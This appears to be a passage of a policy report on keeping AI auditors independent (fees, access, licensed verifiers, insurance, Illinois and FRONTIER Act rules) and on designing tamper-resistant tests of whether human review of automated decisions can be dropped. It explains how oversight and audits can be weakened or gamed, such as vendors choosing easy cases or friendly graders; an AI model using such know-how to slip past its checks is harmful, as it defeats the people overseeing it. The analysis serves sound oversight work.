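Brundage and colleagues recommend several ways to protect auditors' independence. A lead auditor should own no shares in the audited company, and both sides should disclose their financial ties. People moving between the audit firm and the company should observe a waiting period. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to look for an auditor with convenient terms, and an audit firm should avoid depending on any one client for too much of its revenue. Rules in other fields often treat receiving 10 or 15 percent of fees from one client as a warning sign, although a specialist in frontier AI may have too few possible clients to stay below that.

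They also say that the fee must not depend on the result. This removes the most obvious incentive to report favorably, but the auditor may still hope to be hired again. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a company, and a critical report would cut the chance of renewal from 90 to 50 percent. The report would cost the auditor an expected $400,000 in next year's fees alone, even though this year's fee is guaranteed. If an outside body assigned the auditor each year, the auditor would not lose future fees by displeasing the company.

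An unpaid auditor can face the same pressure if it depends on the company for access. AI companies can usually choose whether to let outsiders test unreleased models, and a group that publishes an embarrassing finding may not get the next model. Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs, which tested Claude Code's automated check, work in a field where this is a general concern, but that isn't evidence that they softened their findings.

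Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor from level three upwards. At lower levels they leave the question open and call for urgent research on alternatives, such as a common fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry or payment by insurers. They are cautious because there is little evidence on how well these work. The Gujarat experiment, which provides some of the best evidence available, supports paying from a common fund, but only in combination with the other changes.

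Several of the authors work for organisations that test AI models or insure against their risks, and compulsory audits could bring those organisations more work. The paper's argument about access is still persuasive, because an auditor cannot find a gap between written rules and practice without seeing both.

### The case for auditors inside the company

A company can also employ its own auditors. An *internal audit* department checks how well an organisation manages its risks. It reports directly to the board so that the managers it examines do not control its findings. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) mainly argues that insiders can have deeper and more continuous access than most outsiders. Such a team could examine who has the power to override a system or stop a release, and whether they use that power.

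Internal auditors could also act faster than outside ones. The same paper cites an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit would follow roughly three releases. Internal auditors could review a plan to remove human approval before it took effect, and they could handle secrets that a company would hesitate to show to an outside firm.

Internal auditors depend on the company for their salaries and careers. Reporting to the board protects them from a manager who wants a quick launch, but protects them much less if the board wants the launch too. Gomez and colleagues accept that in-house teams raise greater concerns about independence, and consider having a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists. Brundage and colleagues regard internal audit as too dependent to give outsiders credible assurance on its own.

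The two kinds of audit can support each other. An internal team could keep a record of every override and every change to human review, and an outside auditor could later check a random sample of it. Without that record, the outside auditor might have to rely on what managers remember.

### Licensed private verifiers

Several American proposals would have the government license private auditors, called *independent verification organisations*. These firms would compete to assess AI developers and could lose their licences for bad work. Supporters argue that they would understand the technology better than a government agency and update their methods faster. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this model, argues that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property.

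The most detailed federal version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that two parties sponsor. It distinguishes between two kinds of audit:

- Large developers would hire a third party every year to check whether they follow their own published safety rules.
- The very largest would also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether those rules and the company's practices are good enough. This would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

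The second question is much more useful for decisions about oversight, because a company could promise very little human review, keep that promise and pass the first audit.

The verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not suppress it. It would have to describe any important limits on its access. It could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and the company had failed to fix it. The threat of losing its licence would give a verifier a reason to be accurate, but a weaker one than a back-check, because catastrophes are rare and a lenient verifier might work for years before one exposed its mistakes.

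Developers would still choose and pay their verifier. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this a key design flaw, because verifiers would compete for the business of the companies they judge. A licence sets a minimum standard, but a developer can still choose the licensed firm that scrutinises it least.

### Insurance as an alternative

The Institute for Law and AI would instead require AI developers to carry liability insurance. A developer would still choose its insurer, but an insurer that overlooked a danger would have to pay for any damage that resulted. The institute argues that insurers can therefore act as private regulators. They want to reduce risks so that they can offer lower premiums and attract customers, and once they have sold a policy, every accident they prevent saves them money.

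If ending human review raised the yearly chance of a $500 million claim from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, an insurer that knew this would need to charge about $1 million more a year. The company would then have to weigh that cost against the salaries it saved, even before any accident.

This works only for harm that leads to a claim. If most people who are wrongly refused a benefit never appeal or sue, the insurer has little more reason than the agency to prevent those refusals. A policy limit creates a similar problem for very large losses. An insurer that pays at most $1 billion loses the same amount whether an accident does $1 billion or $50 billion of damage.

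Insurers also have to know what they are insuring, but CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that they often cannot see which models a customer runs, what the models do or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security. Some insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI mistakes, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

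Insurance would therefore probably not remove the need for auditors, but it could change who hires them. An auditor working for the insurer would have a client that loses money if the report is too optimistic. The insurer might prefer an overly pessimistic report, which would justify a higher premium, but competition from other insurers should limit this.

### Which rules are law in December 2026

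No US state yet requires frontier AI developers to undergo independent audits, but Illinois has passed a law that will. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and it requires annual audits from 2028. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

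The independence rules bar the auditor and the developer from having any financial interest in each other apart from the fee, which may not depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The auditor must also have suitable experience and access to the necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026). But the developer hires the auditor, who therefore still has an incentive to please a client who may return. The audit covers compliance with a law about catastrophic risks, so it would not usually examine an ordinary decision to stop reviewing benefit claims or product launches.

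Other rules are voluntary or still only proposals:

- The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to undergo independent external evaluations, at least if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary.
- Connecticut has created a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers. Their certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it from liability.
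- Virginia is studying the model, while a California bill that offered certified developers protection from lawsuits failed this year.
- The last action on the FRONTIER Act that LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists is its referral to House committees on 23 July.

### When the government is the auditor

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes that the federal government itself test AI developers' models and inspect their safety practices. Government auditors do not need to win clients, and the law can give them access that a company would refuse to give a private firm. Private verifiers could still supplement the government's audits.

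Governments have interests too, especially when they assess something they want to use. Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 because the armed services had been judging the weapons they wanted to buy. The office approves the test plans for major weapons, including those that use AI, and its director reports to Congress as well as the defense secretary. This makes it far more independent than a team within a weapons program.

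Congress's design did not protect the office's budget. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support, which the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Hegseth said a review had found redundant work that the law did not require. Some work may have been duplicated, since the armed services also run their own tests. But the savings appear in the budget immediately, while a fault that nobody tested for may appear only when soldiers use the weapon. The order also came from the head of the department whose weapons the office tests, so the design left the testers dependent on an interested party.

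A government may also have little reason to look for faults that favour it. If a benefits system wrongly refuses people, the state saves money, as Australia did for a time under Robodebt. An AI model that too readily helps officials monitor their critics could suit the officials who test it. They might still investigate thoroughly, but a private competitor, a court or the opposition in parliament would have a stronger motive to find the fault.

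An audit body that answers to the legislature reduces this problem, particularly if it has a protected budget and publishes its findings. It still needs its own access to the evidence, which Australia's Ombudsman lacked when it investigated Robodebt.

### Independence, access and expertise

Strict independence rules can leave too few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI at specialised non-profits and government institutes. Many other experts own shares in AI companies or have recently worked for one. A long waiting period after leaving a company would exclude some of the people most likely to recognise a misleading result.

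NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) objected that companies could not comply with a duty to hire an auditor because this work had no recognised standards or certified auditors. NetChoice is a trade group that opposed the bill, but the shortage it described is real. The first required audits come about a year and a half after the law was signed, which leaves some time to train auditors but probably not enough to build a large profession.

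Brundage and colleagues suggest a reasonable compromise in which a recent employee of an AI company works on a narrow technical question under a lead auditor with no financial stake in the company. The former employee could explain how a model's safety filter works, while the lead auditor would decide which parts of the company to examine and what to conclude.

The shortage of experts matters less for many decisions about human review. Judging whether a benefits system wrongly refused a family takes someone who knows the benefit rules, and judging a prescription renewal takes a doctor with the patient's records. Utah has already appointed outside evaluators for its newer health pilots. An institution that lets the vendor choose the graders for such work cannot easily justify that choice by citing a lack of experts.

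## Interests that favour keeping human review

People who want to keep human reviewers can gain from a biased assessment, just as a vendor that wants to remove reviewers can. Outside evaluators can protect an assessment from the vendor, and an institution needs the same protection from people who want reviewers to stay. Some of these people only need a reviewer to be present, and lose nothing if that reviewer catches no errors.

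### Income, authority and blame

Professionals earn money by checking work, and a rule that only they may check it gives them authority over others. American anaesthesia is an example that doesn't involve software. Medicare used to pay hospitals for anaesthesia by specialist nurses only if a doctor supervised them. In 2001 it let states opt out, and 14 had done so by 2005. Dulisse and Cromwell (2010), in *No Harm Found When Nurse Anesthetists Work Without Supervision by Physicians*, found no evidence that deaths or complications rose in those states. The nurses' association funded the study, and the anaesthesiologists' association disputed it. The comparison was open to challenge because states had chosen whether to opt out. The Utah doctors who opposed AI prescription renewals had a similar stake, which is a reason to test their claims but not to dismiss them.

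Officials may keep a useless check because they fear blame. A review might cost $3 million a year and prevent almost nothing, while ending it would carry a 2 percent yearly chance of a scandal that does $20 million of harm. Ending it would save the public $2.6 million a year on average. The official who decides would receive none of that money but could lose their job over the scandal, so they would probably keep the review. Robodebt's officials faced the opposite incentive, because their department could count the savings at once, while the harm took years to become a scandal.

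Human review gives vendors legal cover. If a contract tells the customer to check every output, the vendor can treat any harmful error as the customer's failure to check. The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that large AI developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations can then blame the employee who approved the output. However, vendors may prefer nominal review, because a careful reviewer who rejects many outputs makes the product look slow.

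Firms that sell human review have the most obvious interest in keeping it. Such a firm might offer an agency a free trial, check 500 outputs from the agency's software, change 60 and report an error rate of 12 percent. If independent experts compared the original and changed versions without knowing which was which, they might find that only 15 of the originals were wrong, or 3 percent of the 500. The other 45 changes would be matters of taste or new mistakes.

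### Comparisons that favour the reviewer

A study can make review look necessary by comparing software with a reviewer the agency will never employ. If experts with an hour per case make 10 errors in 1,000 cases and the software makes 30, the software looks three times as bad. But the agency's staff might have only five minutes per case and make 45 errors. The comparison with experts is useful only if the agency is willing to pay for an hour of expert review per case.

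Anecdotes about reviewers who corrected the software can also mislead. A claimant whose caseworker spots a software error may hear about it and tell others. But when a caseworker wrongly refuses a claim that the software would have approved, the claimant usually never learns what the software recommended. Most anecdotes will therefore be about corrected software errors, even if wrongful reversals are more common.

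Human reviewers can do harm when they wrongly reverse an algorithm's recommendation. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter 2023) cites a study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac of American judges who used risk scores. If the judges had followed the algorithm's recommendations, incarceration would have been considerably lower with no loss of public safety. The Dane County bail trial suggested the opposite, so researchers have to count both wrongful and correct reversals in each setting.

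### Elish on people who absorb the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how a person who is kept in an automated system but has little control over it can take the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its makers. She called this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

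Elish's cases include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open while a light in the control room indicated it had closed. On the Air France flight, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched off, leaving control to pilots who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude. Much of the blame fell on the operators.

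A moral crumple zone can also distort the data used to assess oversight. If software makes 50 harmful errors a year and a reviewer stops 10, an incident log may list the other 40 as reviewer failures. The vendor can then say that its product has no recorded faults, and the agency can use the same log to argue that its reviewers are useless.

Elish's account has limits. Operators sometimes do have control and use it badly. For example, investigators counted the Air France crew's control inputs among the causes of the crash. A few well-known accidents also cannot show how often people take undeserved blame. Removing the human operator would not settle who should answer for the harm. The Joint Committee would place responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent the harm, which will often be the developer.

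### Green's demand for evidence

In his 2022 review of 41 oversight policies, which Crick summarises, Ben Green also objects that an agency can answer almost any criticism of a flawed system by promising that a person will check it. If people cannot do that job, he argues, the promise makes the system easier to adopt without making it safer.

Green proposed that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and that evidence supports the kind of human oversight it plans. The public would then review the agency's justification, and it could go ahead only with democratic approval.

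Walter replies that some researchers, including Green, go too far by abandoning human oversight altogether. Walter overstates Green's position, since Green's proposal would allow oversight that the evidence supports. But Walter gives a useful counterexample from a study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, in which child-welfare staff overruled many risk scores that were wrong. For every high-risk use, Walter wants a test of whether outcomes under oversight are better than they would have been if nobody had intervened. Walter would have the law restrict or prohibit oversight that fails this test, so the two proposals are closer than the dispute suggests.

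A harder problem for Green is that the burden of proof can protect a bad status quo. Few agencies have measured how often their caseworkers are wrong, so a profession could demand evidence about the software that it has never supplied about its own work. The agency would also write its own justification and could leave out important facts, as Robodebt's planners did when they removed mention of income averaging from the proposal they sent to Cabinet. Public review helps only if the public learns about such omissions.

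Defenders of review can also argue that catching errors is only one of its purposes. Crick cites work by Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, who distinguish several roles for people in automated systems, such as justifying a decision, taking responsibility for it or slowing the process down. A person who hears a family's reasons before an eviction may be worth keeping even if the outcome rarely changes. But an institution should state the purpose of review before testing it, because defenders can otherwise name a new purpose whenever reviewers fail at the old one.

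### How the law creates demand for a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts important decisions about people made only by automated processing. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, describes it as a general ban with exceptions, such as explicit consent or contractual necessity. Adding a person to the process can therefore take a company outside the ban. The European Commission has proposed making automated decisions easier, but a draft compromise among member states appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

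The United Kingdom has already loosened its version through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose rules on automated decisions have applied in full since 5 February 2026. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations may make many such decisions, with tighter limits for sensitive data. They must tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. These duties do not apply if a human is already meaningfully involved in the decision.

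Organisations have a reason to claim that a person makes the decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, examined employers that use automated recruitment tools. Its *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of them believed their managers made the decisions, but the evidence indicated that the tools did. In one case study, a manager properly reviewed candidates the software marked green but only glanced at those marked red before rejecting them, even though the rejected candidates most needed human review.

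Employers have a good reason not to measure the quality of their managers' reviews, because an employer that found them nominal would have to improve them or accept the extra legal duties. Surveys do not measure that quality either, since they record what organisations say about themselves. In figures cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84 percent of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and only 2 percent reported no oversight.

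The UK law also lets a minister specify, with Parliament's approval, which arrangements count as meaningful involvement. Industries and professions can lobby over that definition. The test is looser for the intelligence services, where a process counts as entirely automated only if it gives no person an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the decision. Giving an official that opportunity is apparently enough to keep a process from counting as entirely automated, even if the official never uses it.

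Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, explain that developers must design systems that people can oversee effectively, and that organisations using the systems must assign competent people to oversee them. Developers must also enable those people to stay aware of automation bias. But people can know about the bias and still be affected by it, and the user organisation controls many of its causes, such as workload. Laux and Ruschemeier add that enforcement will be difficult because it is hard to prove that automation bias affected a particular decision.

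These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of them, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

According to Crick, the Joint Committee rejected a person's mere presence as insufficient in September 2026, and wants reviewers to have enough information and independence to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee also wants a dedicated AI law requiring prior approval for high-risk systems. The government's deadline to respond has passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's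 *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

### Why attention costs more when errors are rare

A law can more easily require a reviewer to be present than make them pay attention. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that motivating reviewers becomes more expensive as AI becomes more reliable. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative explains that an organisation may then rationally rely on the AI alone, delay adopting it or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

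In an invented example, careful checking costs a reviewer $1 of effort per case and catches 80 percent of errors, while careless checking catches none. The employer cannot see the effort, so it pays a bonus whenever the final output is right. Care raises the chance of the bonus only when the software is wrong. If *p* is the software's error rate, the bonus must therefore be at least

$1 / (0.8 × *p*)

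With a loss of $2,000 for each uncaught error, this gives:

| Software's error rate | Value of careful review per case | Bonus needed per correct case |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $80 | $25 |
| 1% | $16 | $125 |
| 0.1% | $1.60 | $1,250 |

The employer pays the bonus on nearly every case, because the software is usually right. Careful review is worth more than the $1 of effort it takes, even at an error rate of 0.1 percent, but this bonus is far too expensive a way to get it.

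Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that when payment depends linearly on accuracy, the required payment grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*. More complex schemes based only on accuracy also need payments that grow without limit, although the proven minimum for these schemes rises much more slowly.

Their solution is to make the software deliberately wrong in a known share of cases and pay the reviewer a bonus for each of these errors they correct. If 2 percent of cases contain such an error, a bonus of $62.50 is enough in the example above and costs the employer an average of $1 per case, however reliable the software becomes. Paying $1,250 for each real error corrected would also cost about $1 per case at the lowest error rate. But a reviewer would earn that bonus only once in 1,250 cases on average, and someone would have to verify every correction.

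These theoretical results apply to reviewers who weigh pay against effort. Many professionals check carefully out of duty or fear of harming someone, so the real cost could be much lower. The results still matter for an assessment, because a falling catch rate may mean that reviewers who could find the errors no longer have a reason to look.

Even a reviewer who is more accurate than the AI may sensibly defer to it. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who accepts the AI's answer unless their own advantage in accuracy is worth the effort. If a right answer is worth $10 more to them than a wrong one, and working it out takes effort they value at $1, they will defer unless they are more than 10 percentage points more accurate than the AI.

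*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a theoretical study by Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine can remain uncertain whether it is better than they are, partly because they do not explore enough. An institution may therefore never learn from its reviewers whether they are needed.

Professions also argue that people must stay in practice in case the software fails. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models this by assuming that people learn mainly from cases the AI gets wrong and lose skill when they are not engaged. In an example with invented values, people must work through half the cases themselves to keep their skill when the AI fails 10 percent of the time, and 91 percent of cases when it fails 1 percent of the time. If the model is right, preserving skill requires people to do much of the work without the AI's answer,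 so the need for practice is a poor argument for paying them to approve that answer.

### How experts respond to a wrong recommendation

Experts can leave an error in place even when they have everything they need to correct it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student exercise, a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, and a list of which of the five answers were correct. Each teacher saw an exercise that deserved either 8 or 2. The researchers randomly told them that either a colleague or an AI had suggested the mark.

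When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks were on average 1.39 points from the correct mark if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague, and 1.59 points if they thought it came from an AI. The paper reports a 22 percent larger gap for the AI, based on a regression estimate of 0.30 points, but the simple averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14 percent. When the suggested mark was too lenient, its supposed source made no statistically significant difference.

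The AI label mattered less than the suggestion itself. The harsh mark was three points too low, and teachers in both groups corrected only about half of that error on average. They were marking one imaginary student in return for a €0.50 donation to charity, so they might take more care with their own pupils. But the result suggests the independence the Joint Committee wants will be hard to achieve if reviewers see the software's answer first.

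Like the managers who glanced at red candidates, the teachers deferred more to the AI when its mistake harmed the person it judged. They deferred more to marks that were too harsh, which hurt the student, than to marks that were too lenient.

Feedback may help. Walter describes an online experiment in which participants who learned how their past decisions had turned out made better ones. Explaining the algorithm helped more participants spot its bias but did not improve decisions on average.

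### When review really adds nothing

Reviewers who catch nothing may lack time, information, authority or a reason to look. An institution can test this by giving some of them all four and seeing whether they catch more. Defenders of review can abuse this argument by saying after any failed test that the reviewers needed still more time, though the cost of that time limits how much more they can reasonably ask for.

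An agency could test reviewers with *seeded errors*, which are known mistakes placed among real cases. Suppose reviewers with two minutes per case catch 20 of 200 seeded errors, while another group catches 90 of 200 when given ten minutes, the full file, the power to reverse decisions and a bonus for each catch. The ordinary reviewers' poor results would then be largely due to their working conditions, and would be weak evidence of what review could achieve.

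If the second group catches only 24, its true catch rate is probably between 8 and 17 percent. If the software makes one harmful error in 1,000 cases and each error causes an average loss of $2,000, even a 17 percent catch rate would prevent only about 34 cents of loss per case. Ten minutes of a reviewer's time at $30 an hour costs $5. Review would be worth that cost only if the average error did at least $29,000 of harm, and wrongful reversals would raise that figure.

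This would be strong evidence against that form of review if the seeded errors resemble the software's real ones and the reviewers are there mainly to catch such errors. An agency that cannot afford to test the better-equipped group can still conclude that its current review is not worth the cost.

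## How to design an assessment that resists motivated choices

Suppose a benefits agency decides one million claims a year. Software proposes each decision, and a caseworker spends ten minutes checking it, which costs $5 a claim, or $5 million a year. The agency wants to know whether it can stop the checking. The software vendor wants the checking to stop, and the caseworkers' union wants it to continue. Eight steps, taken in order, would make it much harder for either side to steer the result. Each step takes time or money, and a determined party can partly evade it.

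### Agreeing on the harms and the margin

People affected by the decisions should help settle which errors count and how much extra error is acceptable. Otherwise the sponsor can set a generous margin, or choose a measure such as average accuracy that hides the worst errors.

The agency convenes a panel of 24 people, including caseworkers, officials and recent claimants, some of whom it had refused. They agree that an average harmful error does $2,000 of damage, counting claimants' losses as well as the agency's. Review that costs $5 a claim therefore pays for itself if it prevents more than 0.25 errors per 100 claims (5/2,000), so the margin is set at that rate. If the panel had put the damage at $4,000, the margin would have been half as wide and the study would have needed four times as many cases.

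The panel costs about $80,000 and takes a couple of months. The agency could get around this step by inviting only satisfied claimants, and the union could press for a margin too small for any study to test. Choosing the claimants at random from last year's applicants would help. Anyone who asks for a smaller margin should also see how many cases a study would need to test it.

### Registering a plan that binds

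The agency then publishes a dated plan before any of the study's cases exist. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) advises that a plan for choosing a policy should name the options and the criterion for choosing between them. Here the options are no review, the present ten-minute review and a half-hour review. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) also recommends that analysts write down what would make them distrust their own result and disclose whether they have a stake in it, such as reporting to the leaders who launched the program. The plan also fixes the number of cases, the main outcome and the end date, so nobody can switch outcomes or end the study early after a week of favorable results.

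Committing to an assessment plan in advance matters most when the assessor and the decision-maker want different things. Kasy and Spiess (2024), in *Optimal Pre-analysis Plans*, modelled an analyst who reports results to a decision-maker. If the two share a goal, the plan adds nothing, because the analyst has no reason to hide anything. If the analyst always wants approval and the decision-maker cannot tell which results exist, a binding plan allows better decisions than any rule without one.

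In their example, an analyst could have up to ten results, such as estimates from ten sites. Because some sites may fail to produce data, the analyst can leave out a bad result and claim that the site produced none. A test that should wrongly approve 5 percent of the time then does so nearly 50 percent of the time. If the decision-maker insisted on seeing all ten results, even a treatment that works would pass less than 5 percent of the time, because an honest analyst rarely has all ten. The best solution is for the analyst to name the available sites in advance and for the decision-maker to assume the worst about any named site whose result is missing. If the vendor registers six offices and reports on five, the sixth counts as a failure.

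The main drawback of a plan is inflexibility. If the benefit rules change halfway through, the plan may no longer fit, so the agency should allow dated amendments by people who have not seen the results for each group. A vendor could evade the plan by running a private pilot first and registering whatever worked. The agency can demand a list of earlier tests, but it will struggle to tell whether the list is complete. Kasy and Spiess also assume that analysts hide results but never invent them, so a plan does not protect against fraud.

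### How strict a test must be to deter a bluff

The plan also has to state how often an unsafe system may pass by luck. Statisticians usually choose 5 or 2.5 percent by convention. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014) instead derives this rate from what the applicant stands to gain.

Suppose a vendor knows that its system is unsafe without human review. The test costs the vendor *c*, and passing it brings a gain of *R*. An unsafe system passes with probability α, the false approval rate. The vendor's expected profit from trying its luck is

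α × *R* − *c*

An unsafe system is therefore not worth submitting when α × *R* is at most *c*, or

α ≤ *c* / *R*

If the test costs $1 million and passing is worth $50 million, α can be at most 2 percent. If passing is worth $500 million, the limit falls to 0.2 percent. Similarly, if a lottery's prize grows while the ticket price stays the same, the odds of winning must fall for the ticket to remain a bad buy.

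Tetenov's regulator plans for the worst case, because anyone can think up an unlimited number of bad proposals. If those proposals arrived whatever the regulator did, the only safe policy would be to refuse everything, since any test lets some of them through. But applicants choose whether to pay for a test, and a strict enough test deters those who know their proposal is bad. The regulator can then safely approve proposals that pass. Provided better proposals tend to produce better results, *c* / *R* is the best level for this regulator, because a stricter test would only turn away more good proposals.

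*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the point with an example in which a drug trial costs $10 million and 5 percent of useless drugs win approval. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company gains $40 million. If companies test 20 useless drugs for every effective one and the trial detects 80 percent of effective drugs, 56 percent of the approved drugs would be useless.

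The threshold varies a lot. *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (Tetenov, 2017) calculates a threshold of 14.9 percent for an average drug in late-stage trials, but only 2.7 percent for one with sales typical of the top tenth of drugs. Bates and colleagues modeled simplified versions of American drug approval with trial costs of $50 million. When approval required two successful trials, a placebo was unprofitable even if approval was worth $10 billion. When one success out of two was enough, the same placebo had an expected profit of $444 million at that approval value.

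The formula depends on several assumptions that often fail when an agency buys software, including that the applicant pays for the test. If the agency pays for the whole pilot, *c* is close to zero for the vendor, and no realistic test will deter a bluff. The benefits agency could charge an entry fee. If ending review is worth $10 million to the vendor and an unsafe system would pass 2.5 percent of the time, a fee of $250,000 removes the expected profit from submitting one. The fee will not deter an official who champions the purchase, since the official doesn't pay it.

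The applicant also has to know, or judge reasonably, how good the system is. A vendor that sincerely overrates its product will still pay the fee and apply. Bates and colleagues show that cautious applicants with bad products also stay away, but some cautious applicants with good products may do the same. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) makes the related point that a regulator's error rate depends on companies' appetite for risk and on what they already know.

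Repeated attempts do no harm if each costs the full amount, because an attempt that loses money on average still does so when repeated. But a second attempt is often much cheaper. If it costs $50,000 and has a 2 percent chance of earning $50 million, its expected payoff is $1 million, so the vendor should keep trying. The formula also assumes that the stated α is accurate, but a vendor that can choose easy cases or friendly graders has a much better chance of passing than α.

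Even if every assumption holds, the threshold only deters bluffing. If the test costs $1 million and passing is worth $2 million, the threshold would allow half of all unsafe systems to pass. That might deter dishonest vendors, but it would be reckless towards claimants if honest vendors are often wrong. An agency should use the incentive threshold or the level that the potential harm justifies, whichever is stricter.

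The same calculation applies to a company that sells human review. If it spends $20,000 on a free trial hoping to win a $2 million contract, the trial must have at most a 1 percent chance of wrongly indicating that review is needed.

### Drawing cases and withdrawing review by lottery

Someone other than the vendor, such as the state auditor, draws the test cases from all claims received over six months. This stops the vendor from choosing easy claims to test its software on, and it costs little. An office could still divert difficult claims to a separate queue before the draw, so the auditor also needs a count of the diverted claims.

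Only after the software has proposed a decision on a claim does a computer randomly select whether a caseworker will check it, so no supervisor can steer a messy file into one group. With a margin of 0.25 percentage points and an error rate of 2 percent, the formula for a non-inferiority trial gives about 49,000 cases per group, and the agency uses 50,000.

Because chance alone decides who is in each group, the agency can compare what happens to the people in them, including harms that nobody thought to grade. The comparison can reliably detect only fairly large differences. If 400 people in the reviewed group needed emergency hardship payments, the study would have about a four in five chance of detecting a rise to 485 in the other group, and would be less likely to detect a smaller one.

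The main drawback of the lottery is that it lets through errors that caseworkers would have caught. Caseworkers or the vendor's support staff could also spoil the comparison by quietly checking claims that the lottery had excluded from review. Most of these checks would show up in logs of who opened each file.

### Blind grading and seeded errors

The agency can measure the effect of review more precisely and more cheaply within the reviewed group by storing the software's proposal before the caseworker opens the file. If the caseworker leaves the proposal alone, the claimant gets the same decision as without review. The agency therefore needs to check only the changed decisions to count the errors that review removed or added.

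Suppose caseworkers change 600 of the 50,000 proposals. Graders decide those claims without seeing what the software or the caseworker chose. The auditor mixes in 5,400 unchanged claims so that graders cannot tell which ones are disputed. This design keeps either side's answer from becoming the reference standard, and it prevents anyone from raising a score by seeking second opinions only on unwelcome verdicts, as happened in Utah's prescription pilot. The unchanged claims also show how many errors the software and the caseworker both missed, and so how much a better form of review might gain.

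This costs about $250,000 with two graders per claim at $20 each, and a third where they disagree. Grading all 100,000 claims in the study the same way would cost more than $4 million. Graders might still recognise the software from its wording, or misread the rules in the same way as the caseworkers. The auditor can remove standard phrases, and can also assign graders at random from other offices and pay them centrally, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution auditors.

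The auditor can measure the catch rate directly by planting claims with known errors among those that caseworkers review. Ordinary caseworkers get 400 of these, and a second group, who have the full file and half an hour per claim, get another 400. The comparison tests what more time would achieve, so neither side can simply assert it. The auditor builds the planted claims from closed files under invented names, so missing one harms nobody.

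The errors cost about $40,000 to prepare, and the extra time for the second group costs $100,000. A manager could warn the caseworkers that a test is under way. The person who writes the errors could also make them too easy or nearly impossible to find, so copying real errors found in earlier appeals is safer.

### Publishing the results and reducing review in stages

The plan sets a date for publishing all the results, including those for each office and each week. An independent statistician holds the data and can publish without the agency's permission. This prevents a sponsor from showing only its best site, or shelving an unwelcome report as Australia's welfare department did with PwC's draft on Robodebt. Some vendors may refuse to take part on these terms, and the statistician has to protect claimants' privacy. An agency can still play down a bad result in a press release, but others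 can correct it from the published results.

Even after a good result, the agency should withdraw review gradually. It first withdraws review from a quarter of the claims that passed the test, then from half and finally from 95 percent, with at least three months at each stage. Caseworkers keep checking a random 5 percent permanently. One favourable study therefore can't decide the question for good, and the agency learns of new problems while it can still respond.

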